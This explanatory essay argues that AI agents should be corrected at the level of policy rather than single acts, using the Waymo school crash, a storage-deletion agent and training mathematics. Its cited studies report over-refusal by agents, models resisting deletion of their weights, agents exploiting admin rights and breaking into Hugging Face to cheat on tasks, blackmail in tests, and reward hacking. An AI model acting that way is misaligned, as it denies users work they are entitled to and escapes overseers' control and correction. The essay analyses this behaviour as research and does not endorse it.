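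On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision. At about 8:30 in the morning, the girl got out of a car queuing outside the school and quickly crossed in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her, and she had minor injuries.

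Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy of a car at 6 mph. Waymo called the difference in speed a demonstration of its technology's safety benefit, but it did not publish the calculation or the video.

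The main objection is that the comparison starts too late. Philip Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that NIEON measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible and leaves out how cautiously the driver should have approached. He would compare the car with a "careful and competent" human, who would see double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time and expect a child to run out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release the video.

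A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. On Waymo's figures, its car reduced the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6², or 253, and the modeled human driver reduced it by 17² − 14², or 93.

| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
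| Waymo car, as reported | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, in Waymo's model | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| Waymo car approaching more slowly | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Attentive human approaching more slowly | 10 mph | 3 mph or less |

The last two rows assume that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the car, which nobody can know. They suggest that a cautious human with slower reactions could have done better than the Waymo, and that the Waymo could have avoided the collision by driving 2 mph slower.

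Those 2 mph may also matter legally. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concludes that the Waymo was probably speeding moments earlier. That is a reasonable guess, but the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the slower zone.

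A rule of driving slowly past a school at drop-off is easy to justify in advance. The reasons for caution that Koopman lists were there before the girl appeared, and slowing from 17 to 10 mph along 300 feet of road adds about eight seconds. Waymo could reply that critics picked the slower approach after learning that a child ran out. That is a fair warning about hindsight, since slower always looks better after a collision and a car that crawled past every parked vehicle would be useless. The car may also have already slowed for the school, as 17 mph was well under the 25 mph limit. But Waymo's comparison doesn't address whether its cars slow down enough near schools at drop-off.

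Federal investigators are looking at that broader question. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to find out whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The evaluation covers about 3,067 vehicles and includes how Waymo intends its system to behave near schools. NHTSA has reported no outcome so far. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its March account.

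A pattern of incidents is better evidence about a policy than a single collision. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles for illegally passing school buses. Waymo had recalled its software to fix this, but most of the incidents under review happened after it said the fix was complete. Comparing a single crash with what an attentive human driver would have done would not have revealed that the violations continued.

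### Choosing the comparison

The dispute over Santa Monica is mostly about which driver to compare the car with. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* treats Koopman's careful driver as a stricter standard than the attentive driver. A reviewer of the storage agent also has to choose what to compare it with, and the verdict depends on that choice. The table assumes that a person doing the job without the agent would spend $30 of time per volume and make 1 error in 10,000.

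| Policy | Worth if a loss costs $20,000 | Worth if a loss costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect hindsight | Just under $50 | Just under $50 |
| **The agent checks, then deletes** | **$40** | **$20** |
| The agent asks a person, then deletes | $33 | $29 |
| A person does the whole job | $18 | $14 |
| No agent, and the company keeps paying | $0 | $0 |

With perfect hindsight, an agent would delete every volume except the live ones. Every policy that acts under uncertainty falls short of that standard, so a reviewer who uses it will fault the policy for every loss.

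A milder version is to find which of the company's rules would have done best over the past month, but the answer depends heavily on luck. With 1,000 deletions and no losses, checking earns $50,000 and asking would have earned $35,000. With one loss, checking earns $30,000 and asking would have earned $31,000 on average. A loss occurs in about 39% of months, and in each of them the company would conclude that it should have asked. Hindsight is still useful for suggesting new rules, such as asking about recently cleared volumes, as long as the company tests them on other cases.

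To be sound, a policy should be the best one known at the time. Checking meets this standard when a loss costs $20,000, but not when it costs $60,000. It is harder to decide which alternatives count as available. Suppose the cloud provider had offered to keep deleted volumes for 100 days at $2 each, which would have rescued nine in ten of the lost ones. Checking with this service would have been worth $47. If the offer was on the provider's price list and nobody looked, the company's policy was flawed, even though it was the best of the three it considered. A reviewer should therefore include alternatives that a reasonable search would have found, and be able to name the document or test that would have revealed them.

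When an agent takes over a human's job, it is natural to compare it with a competent human, and the public may insist on it. The comparison is misleading if it covers only mistakes. The storage agent destroys live data five times as often as a person would, but if each loss costs $20,000, the agent is still worth more than twice as much per volume as the person. The human standard can also be too lenient. If each loss costs $60,000, checking is still better than having a person do the whole job, but having the agent ask is better still, and a company that compared checking only with a person would miss this. The reviewer also has to specify which kind of human to use, because an average driver, an attentive one and a careful one would have approached that school differently.

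Having no agent is the lowest standard, but it is the one to use when deciding whether to switch the agent off. An agent that deletes without checking loses $150 a volume, so it falls short of even that. The comparison has to include whatever would replace the agent. Without the Waymo, the passenger it had just dropped off would probably have come in a car with a human driver. When a reviewer looks only at the incident, having no agent always seems best, because an agent that was never running could not have caused the loss. That is true whether the policy was sound or flawed, so comparing a single incident with having no agent can't help the reviewer tell which it was.

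## How correcting single acts can teach a worse policy

After losing a volume, the storage company will want to stop the agent from doing the same thing again. It could ask the developer to train the agent against the deletion, or add a warning to the agent's instructions. Both are act-level corrections, which target a single act because of how it turned out. A policy-level correction is instead based on how the agent performs across all the situations its rule covers. If the agent was following a sound policy, an act-level correction is likely to replace it with a worse one.

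### How training weighs one outcome

Reinforcement learning can improve a policy using nothing but outcomes. In its simplest form, called policy gradient, the agent acts, the developer scores the run, and software adjusts the numbers inside the model, θ, by a small amount:

change in θ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. G is the return, α is a small step size, and b is a baseline, usually the average return. The update makes an action more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the gap.

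Checked deletion is worth $40 on average, so $40 is the baseline. A deletion that destroys live data returns −$19,950, which is $19,990 below the baseline, so it pushes the policy away from deletion with a weight of 19,990. An ordinary deletion returns $50, or $10 above the baseline, and pushes toward deletion with a weight of 10. In 2,000 typical deletions, one destroys live data and the other 1,999 push toward deletion with a combined weight of 1,999 × 10 = 19,990. The opposing pushes cancel, so the policy doesn't change.

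If the agent sometimes asks a person first, training also moves it towards the better option. Suppose it asks first for 10% of volumes and deletes the rest after a check. The baseline is then 0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $33, or $39.30. Deleting after a check averages $0.70 above the baseline and asking averages $6.30 below it, so the agent gradually asks less.

The balance holds only over many deletions. A batch of 100 has a 95% chance of containing no loss, in which case it pushes the agent toward deletion with a total weight of 1,000. A batch with one loss pushes the agent away from deletion with a weight of 19,000. A developer who stopped training just after a batch with a loss could end up with a timid agent.

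The simplest version also gives every action in a run the same credit or blame. The loss therefore counts against the ownership check as well as the deletion that followed it. Over a full sample, the harmless runs cancel this out, but a developer who trains only on the run that ended in the loss makes the agent a little less likely to check ownership.

### Training only on incidents

An incident review includes the one deletion that caused a loss and leaves out the 1,999 ordinary ones. Correcting the agent from that review discourages deletion, with no ordinary cases to offset the effect, so the agent moves towards asking a person every time.

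Asking every time leaves the company $7 a volume worse off, or $14,000 over 2,000 volumes. But nobody opens an incident review because an employee spent a few minutes answering a question, so the people who made the correction never see the harm it causes.

The drift can look like progress. Suppose that after each loss the developer trains the agent to ask about another tenth of its volumes, chosen at random. After ten losses, the agent will ask about all of them. This takes about 37,000 volumes on average, or three years at 1,000 a month. By then the loss rate has fallen by four-fifths, so a chart of incidents shows steady improvement, even though the value of each volume has fallen from $40 to $33.

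The corrections need not end there, because asking doesn't prevent every loss. They could continue until the agent deletes nothing, which is worth $0.

Developers often correct an act by writing down what the agent should have done and training the model to imitate it. This leaves the same gap, because the new example shows the agent asking about one live volume and omits the 1,999 where asking would have wasted money. Companies can also make this mistake without training the model. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a lesson written after one unlucky failure led some later copies of a model to choose the worse tool.

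### Deming's funnel

People were making this mistake long before there were AI agents. Deming demonstrated it by dropping marbles through a funnel towards a target on a sheet of paper. Each marble rolls a little way in a random direction before it stops. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, describe four rules for aiming the funnel:

1. Leave it over the target.
2. After each drop, move it from its current position to compensate for the last miss.
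3. After each drop, position it as far from the target as the last miss, on the opposite side.
4. Move it to wherever the last marble stopped.

Leaving the funnel alone gives the least variation. Compensating from its current position doubles the variance, as the case of misses along a single line shows. Let eₙ be the random error of the nth marble, with variance σ². After the first marble misses by e₁, the operator moves the funnel by −e₁, so the second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The operator then moves the funnel by −(e₂ − e₁), which puts it at −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every result after the first contains two independent errors, so its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Under the third rule, the marbles swing more and more widely from side to side, and under the fourth they wander away from the target.

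Deming called this tampering, which means reacting to the ordinary variation of a process as though something had changed. Georgantzas and Orsini give the example of a meeting room where each person who walks in adjusts the thermostat, so the temperature varies more than if everyone had left it alone. The Deming Institute lists adjusting a process because one result fell outside its requirements as another example.

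The storage company would be tampering if it responded to every loss by making the agent wait longer before treating a volume as idle, and to every quiet month by shortening the wait. If the original wait was the best one, these changes would keep the agent away from it.

Most companies react only to losses. A funnel operator who did the same would move the funnel right whenever a marble landed on the left, and never move it back. The funnel would creep right until no marble could land on the left, just as the storage agent ends up deleting nothing.

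Deming's experiment assumes that the funnel starts over the target. If it starts a foot off, leaving it alone is a bad idea. An operator can fix this by moving the funnel to offset only a small fraction, k, of each miss. The variance is then 2σ²/(2 − k). With k at one-tenth, the variance is only 5% higher than with a fixed funnel, and the initial error shrinks by a tenth with every drop. Reinforcement learning takes small steps for much the same reason.

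### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on one, hot or cold. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this kind of learning the hot stove effect and offers it as another explanation for aversion to risk and change, which people usually attribute to the character of an individual or a culture.

The effect arises because a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and eventually discovers the mistake, while one who underrates it stops choosing it and never finds out. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias persists even if the learner chooses the option less often instead of abandoning it. Denrell has also used the effect to explain risk aversion, in work that includes *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), and to offer new interpretations of discrimination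 and in-group bias.

Suppose many companies start with checked deletion, and each switches to asking if its first loss brings its average below the $33 that asking is worth. After n deletions and one loss, the average is 50 − 20,000/n dollars, which is below $33 if n is 1,176 or less. About 44% of companies will have their first loss by then and switch to a worse policy. A company that gets through its first 5,000 deletions without a loss will overrate the policy, but it will keep deleting, and later losses will correct its estimate.

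If the agent asks before deleting, the company can still learn whether to go back to deleting without asking, because people's answers show what would have happened. If they stop 4 deletions in every 10,000 and miss 1 live volume, the company can work out that checked deletion would have failed 5 times, or once in 2,000, provided it records the answers and adds them up. An agent that leaves idle volumes alone provides no such evidence, so its excess caution can last indefinitely.

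### Refusing too much

Language models are known to over-refuse, meaning they turn down acceptable requests because they resemble harmful ones, and agents do this too. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 sets of four tasks, with each set using the same tools and the same sort of work. In each set, one task looks risky but is authorized, and another looks routine but involves something forbidden. An agent that reacts only to appearances will get both wrong.

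| Model | Completes risky-looking, authorized tasks | Blocks routine-looking, forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Some of these failures come from inability, so the left-hand column doesn't measure caution alone, but caution clearly matters. When GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenClaw, software that encourages agents to keep acting until they finish, it completed 36.6% of the authorized tasks and still blocked just as many forbidden actions. The "uncensored" version of Qwen, a label that usually means somebody has altered the model to refuse less, completed far more authorized work but let through many more forbidden actions.

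The trade-off between over-refusal and unsafe actions is not fixed. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many of the authorized tasks. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in conversations averaging about 15 turns. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both over-refusal, at 33%, and unsafe actions, at 58%. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 7% and 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an over-refusal rate of 17%.

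Chat models have almost stopped refusing the harmless prompts in older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August. They refused 0.4–2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a 2023 collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, but 15–45% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection. We would expect this gap if developers had corrected the examples they knew about and the corrections had little effect on other prompts. But FalseReject is harder by design, so these figures can't show how much of the gap comes from narrow fixes.

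Jordan also found that about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from a separate filter that stopped the request before or during the reply. A developer who saw only the blocked requests might retrain the model to be less cautious, which would weaken its judgement and leave the filter unchanged.

These tests measure over-refusal but don't show what caused it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer to showing the cause because its researchers trained the models themselves. In a pilot, they used similar training to teach six small open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tools involved, and then gave the models tools. In three of them, harmful tool calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, and the models still made 95–99% of the harmless calls. Two others stopped using their tools even for harmless requests, and the sixth broke down and repeated itself. The researchers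 trained each model only once, so another attempt might turn out differently.

The timing of safety training may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models refused fewer harmless requests when safety measures were introduced earlier in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A correction made after an incident comes much later, when the model is in use.

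### How far a correction spreads

A developer who trains a model on one act can't be sure which lesson the model will learn, because several lessons can fit the same example. The storage agent could learn from the lost sales volume to ask before deleting sales data, to ask before deleting anything with a blank owner field, or to avoid responsibility in general. According to Anthropic, one reason training on demonstrations can fail is that the examples don't specify how the model should generalize from them.

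Sometimes a correction generalizes too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional tests that give it a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. They began with the obvious correction, training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant declines the unethical option.

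| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much training with reasons | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of examples of advising users on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think it through. These examples are much less like the tests, yet they worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They also gave the best result on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better.

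Training directly on scenarios that resemble the tests can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk, since the model may learn to hide an intention and still act on it.

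The effects of training can also spread much further than the developer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later that year, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a similar effect from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended.

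Results from inoculation prompting suggest why this happens. During training, the developer tells the model that the bad behaviour is allowed in this exercise. The model still learns the behaviour, but it tends to behave better elsewhere than a model trained on the same acts without permission. What a model learns from an act therefore seems to depend on what the act implies about the sort of model it is. Such methods may not remove the problem entirely, since common interventions can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

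Anthropic's constitution applies this idea to well-meant rules. If a model learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, it may conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than "meeting the needs of the person". The storage agent could draw a similar conclusion if the developer trained it to ask about obviously empty volumes. It might then fill its reports with needless warnings, because these also protect it from blame.

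Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and gives no experiment to support it. It argues that a narrow rule changes how the model sees itself, and that this self-image then changes its behaviour elsewhere. The second step has better evidence than the first.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) taught each of five models different accounts of what it was, then tested how it behaved. In one account, the model was its parameters, or weights, and would end when they were gone. The training text contained no preferences or actions. Models taught that they were their parameters refused to let someone delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often than before. Across all the accounts and tests, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. The models did not become more self-protective in general, and they were often more willing to accept changes to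 things they had not learned to identify with.

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a related result by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text in which the models claimed to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down and dislike of having their reasoning monitored, neither of which was in the text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the two open models tested.

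Both experiments gave the model a self-description directly. Testing Anthropic's claim would instead mean training one model to follow a needlessly defensive rule and another to follow a sensible version of it, then checking whether the first became more defensive about other subjects.

Current models already do something close to what the constitution's example describes. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of advice on mental health treatment, found that Claude Opus 5 recommended seeing a professional in 96.5% of its answers to people asking for themselves, and GPT-5.5 in 99.6%. This could be self-protection or good advice. Opus 5 gave the same recommendation in only 62.5% of its answers to clinicians, so it was at least adjusting its advice to the reader.

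### Rewarding a bad act that worked

Judging single acts by their outcomes also rewards bad decisions that happen to end well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded them for similar behaviour.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a weakness that let it write files where the library was stored, used this to read the original program, and copied it. The copy was correct, so the agent earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, on a site with no way to set one. It found that its browser was running with administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

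A few such cases can matter because the policy-gradient update compares each run's score with the average. Suppose a task is impossible to do honestly, and the agent cheats in 1 of 100 attempts. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average, or baseline, is 0.01. The cheating run gets a push of +0.99, and each honest run gets a push of −0.01. In the storage example, good and bad results of the same action cancelled out. Here they don't, because cheating always succeeds and honest work always fails.

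OpenAI found that this kind of probing and cheating both became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this habit spread from training with an official collaboration tool, which would be another case of a learned behavior spreading further than intended. The increases during training are consistent with rewards having caused them, but a firm test would require retraining the model without those rewards.

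OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But each patch blocks only one shortcut, and an agent that has learned to look for shortcuts can find another. It is also hard to specify what the agent should stop doing, because a clever shortcut is often what the developer wants. Fixing or removing the impossible tasks would at least eliminate cases where training rewards only cheating, although OpenAI says the size of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

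### Where learning from outcomes works

Learning from outcomes can still work when training uses a full and fair sample. Luck then averages out, so no reviewer has to decide whether a particular loss was bad luck. Such training can also reveal flaws in a policy that every expert believes is sound.

The main drawback is that this takes a lot of data. The standard deviation of returns is about $447 for checked deletion and about $200 for asking, so the agent would have to handle almost 20,000 volumes under each rule before the $7 difference in average return was twice its standard error.

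Developers sometimes cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, which is dangerous when the rare losses matter most. If the developer counted every loss as $1,000, deleting without a check would appear to be worth $40 a volume, and asking would appear to be worth $34.90. The true figures are −$150 for deleting without a check and $33 for asking.

A developer who already knows the risks can avoid most of the noise by scoring each deletion on its expected cost. A checked deletion then scores $40 whether or not it destroys anything, and an unchecked one scores −$150. With a baseline of $40, the unlucky deletion produces no push, while a skipped check produces a push of −190 even if it did no harm. These are the skill terms from dividing a return into skill and luck. The method depends on good estimates of the risk, because the agent will learn any mistake in them.

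There is also good evidence that showing people the consequences can improve their feedback. Many developers train models on ratings that people give right after a conversation, when they can only guess how useful the advice will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained this way. The assistants learned to please customers, for example by falsely saying that a television had the resolution they wanted. Ratings rose during training while the advice became less useful.

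Liang and colleagues then trained other assistants on ratings given after the rater had learned the outcome. A larger language model played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase, and gave the ratings. 200 people then tried one type of assistant or the other in ten shopping scenarios.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
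| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants trained with hindsight also did better than the original model on tests of truthfulness and privacy, even though their training covered only shopping.

The advice to hide outcomes from reviewers applies to a different situation. These customers couldn't see the products' features, so they learned from the outcome whether the assistant had been honest. In Holmstrom's terms, the outcome was an informative signal, whereas a lost volume isn't one when a complete log already shows the agent's check. The assistants also learned from 10,000 comparisons that nobody had selected for bad outcomes, and luck played little part, since a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. If Liang and colleagues had trained only on disappointed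 customers, the assistants might have learned to advise against buying anything.

### When correcting one act is safe

Some acts are wrong whatever policy produced them, such as breaking into another company's systems to pass a test, or deleting a finance volume after being told to ask first. No number of harmless cases could justify them, because a break-in is wrong even when it causes no damage. A developer can train against such an act after a single incident, or before one has happened.

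Anthropic's constitution generally recommends judgement over rules, but it allows firm rules when mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes essential, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A rule against break-ins meets all three conditions, while a rule against deleting volumes with no listed owner meets none if each loss is $20,000, unless attackers have started removing owners' names.

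For ordinary mistakes, correcting a single act is reasonably safe if the act was bad given what the agent knew at the time and would be just as bad everywhere the correction is likely to reach. Skipping the ownership check meets both conditions, because it loses $190 on average and is never the better choice. Training the agent to check every time therefore improves its policy, even if the incident that revealed the problem was a coincidence. Deleting a volume after checking meets neither condition, because it was a good decision given the information available and would be for nearly every similar volume.

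Narrow faults are the easiest to correct. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a weakness such as a particular jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules). They advise against this when the incident is a symptom of a broader problem, as they believe blackmail was. The reviewer therefore needs some idea of why the agent acted as it did before the developer retrains it.

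Nobody can predict how far a correction will spread, so the developer has to measure it. Repeating the incident with the corrected agent shows only that it has learned the example. The developer should also test it in situations that look different but call for the same behaviour, and in ordinary ones where the old behaviour was right. For the storage agent, the ordinary situations would be several hundred idle volumes that it used to delete without trouble. If the corrected agent asks a person about none of 300 such volumes, the rule of three puts its true rate of asking below about 1%, and its questions would cost the company at most 7 cents a volume on average.

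## Choosing a remedy that fits the finding

A review of one lost volume can end in any of five findings, and a remedy that suits one may do harm under another. Retraining the agent makes sense if it never checks for owners, but will probably make things worse if it checked and was unlucky.

| Finding | What the storage agent did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky instance | Checked, found no owner and deleted, as the best available rule required | Compensate the sales team, record the loss, leave the policy alone |
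| Departure from a sound policy | Skipped a check that it usually makes | Make the check reliable |
| Bad information or tools | Relied on records from which office staff had removed the owner's name | Repair the records or the tool |
| Flawed policy | Deleted without asking, although a loss costs $60,000 | Retrain the agent or rewrite the rule for every volume it covers |
| Knowing breach | Saw an owner's name, understood the rule and deleted anyway | Remove its permission to delete and look for other breaches |

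Even if the loss was bad luck, the company gained from all the other deletions, so it should compensate the sales team out of those savings. At 1,000 deletions a month, it should expect about six losses a year. A reserve of $200,000 would cover ten, which is enough in about 96% of years, and the deletions save $600,000 a year before losses. The company should also include this loss in its running count, because enough "unlucky" losses would show that the policy was worse than the company thought.

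If the agent skips 1 check in 20, its actual policy is worth $30.50 a volume, against $40 for the rule the company meant it to follow. Closing that gap is worth $9,500 a month. Retraining might close it, but a delete tool that rejects any volume the agent has not just looked up is more dependable and doesn't change the agent's other behaviour.

Retraining can't fix some faults. For example, the early Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's security tests needed a working command for abandoning its task. At Railway, the equivalent repairs would be narrower access tokens and a 48-hour undo on the interface that agents use. But when the environment is at fault, the agent may also be at fault. Anthropic's configuration error explains how Mythos 5 reached real systems, but not why it disregarded the evidence that they were real, so the model needs to change as well.

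When the policy itself is flawed, the company has to work out where else the policy applies. Suppose it loses a customer database, and 10% of its idle volumes are databases that would cost $100,000 each to lose. The rest would cost $20,000 each.

| Rule | Worth per volume |
|---|---|
| Check, then delete everything | $36.00 |
| Ask a person about everything | $32.20 |
| Ask about databases, check and delete the rest | $38.50 |

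A company that thought only about the lost database might make the agent ask about everything, which would be the worst of the three options.

If an agent knowingly breaks a rule, stopping it is justified even before anyone has fully explained the breach. If a person takes over the work in the meantime, at $18 a volume instead of $40, the suspension costs $22,000 a month. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the main model, so outside investigators could not re-run it. A developer would do better to keep such a model available to investigators in an isolated environment. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

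Reviewers often can't tell a slip from a breach at first. In that case, suspending the agent is a better first step than retraining it, because the company can lift the suspension if the incident turns out to have an innocent explanation.

### Testing a correction before adopting it

A correction to a policy has a benefit and a cost, and the company needs to measure both. Suppose the developer retrains the storage agent to be more careful about blank owner fields. Let a be the share of ordinary volumes about which the corrected agent now asks a person, and b the share of live ones. Asking costs $15. A live volume turns up once in 2,000, a person saves four in five of them, and each one saved is worth $20,000. The gain per volume is therefore:

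gain = 8b − 15a

If the agent asks about everything, a and b are both 1 and the company loses $7 per volume. The correction saves money only if the agent is nearly twice as likely to ask about a live volume as about an ordinary one.

To show this, the company needs separate samples, such as 300 ordinary idle volumes and 100 protected copies of live volumes with the owner's name removed. Replaying the incident can't show it, and a sample of 300 ordinary volumes is not enough because it has only a 14% chance of including a live one.

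Suppose the corrected agent asks about 60 of the 300 and 70 of the 100. The estimated gain is 8 × 0.7 − 15 × 0.2, or $2.60 a volume, with a 95% confidence interval from about $1.60 to $3.60. The company should adopt the correction if the live copies resemble the volumes it really loses. If somebody chose the live copies for their similarity to the sales team's volume, b will be too high.

The company could then run the corrected agent alongside the old one for a month, recording the corrected agent's decisions without carrying them out. Reviewers would need to read only the cases where the two agents disagree, perhaps 200 out of 1,000.

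Two models in *Before Retrieval Begins* stopped using their tools even for harmless requests, and both would have passed a test that counted only harmful tool calls. To avoid too narrow a test, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic checked their training against a broader assessment as well as the blackmail scenarios.

Measuring both alignment and usefulness is not enough if the tests leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic compared its two versions of Mythos 5 on both, but never on an exercise like the one in which the released version did serious harm.

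### When a sound policy should change

A finding that the policy was sound concerns the day the company adopted it. The incident may have taught the company something since.

A loss may cost more than anyone thought. Asking becomes the better policy when the average loss exceeds $37,500, but a single $60,000 loss may not raise the average that far. If the ten losses before it averaged $20,000, the average is now about $23,600 and checked deletion is still better. But if this loss cost $60,000 because staff spent weeks rebuilding the data, and the earlier figures had always left out staff time, then every previous loss was undervalued too.

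The incident may also draw attention to a cheap safeguard. With an expected loss of $10 per deletion, a safeguard that costs c dollars per deletion and prevents a share s of the losses is worth having when c is less than 10s. Keeping deleted volumes for 100 days costs $2 per deletion and rescues nine in ten, which prevents $9 of the expected loss. The company should buy the service even if it only became available last week. Each safeguard leaves less for the next one to prevent, though. Once deleted volumes are recoverable, the expected loss falls to $1, so asking a person would prevent at most 80 cents of it.

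The hardest case is a loss that nobody can reverse and whose probability nobody knows. Suppose wiping the backups would cost the company $50 million. If each deletion had a 1 in 1.25 million chance of wiping them, the expected loss would cancel the whole $40 gain, and the company would need centuries of deletions to show that the true rate is lower. It might not survive a wipe to correct its estimate. The agent doesn't need the backups for its work, so the company would lose almost nothing by removing its access to them.

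### "The policy was defensible" as a standing excuse

Agents lose volumes under both sound and flawed policies, so no single loss can disprove a company's claim that its policy was defensible. The company could make that claim after every incident, and it has a reason to, since it keeps the savings while somebody else may bear the loss. Anthropic withdrew parts of its first account of its security incidents after two months, which shows how easily a developer can reach a lenient verdict too early.

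Psychologists have studied a similar problem in research on human accountability. People can be required to justify how they made a decision, which is process accountability, or to answer for its results, which is outcome accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. Many researchers came to favour process accountability. In laboratory studies, people accountable for outcomes tended to think less carefully and to persist with failing investments.

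Accountability for process gives people a ready excuse for poor results, however. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes conforming to standard practice as politically prudent, because someone whose results are poor can still claim to have followed best practice. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) calls this risk mindless conformity and the opposite risk reckless deviation.

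Chang and colleagues also produced the strongest evidence for outcome accountability. They randomly assigned more than 1,800 forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament with 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Some forecasters were judged only on accuracy. Others were judged on process, with half their score based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating their forecasts often, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their reasoning. A hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and process.

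The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
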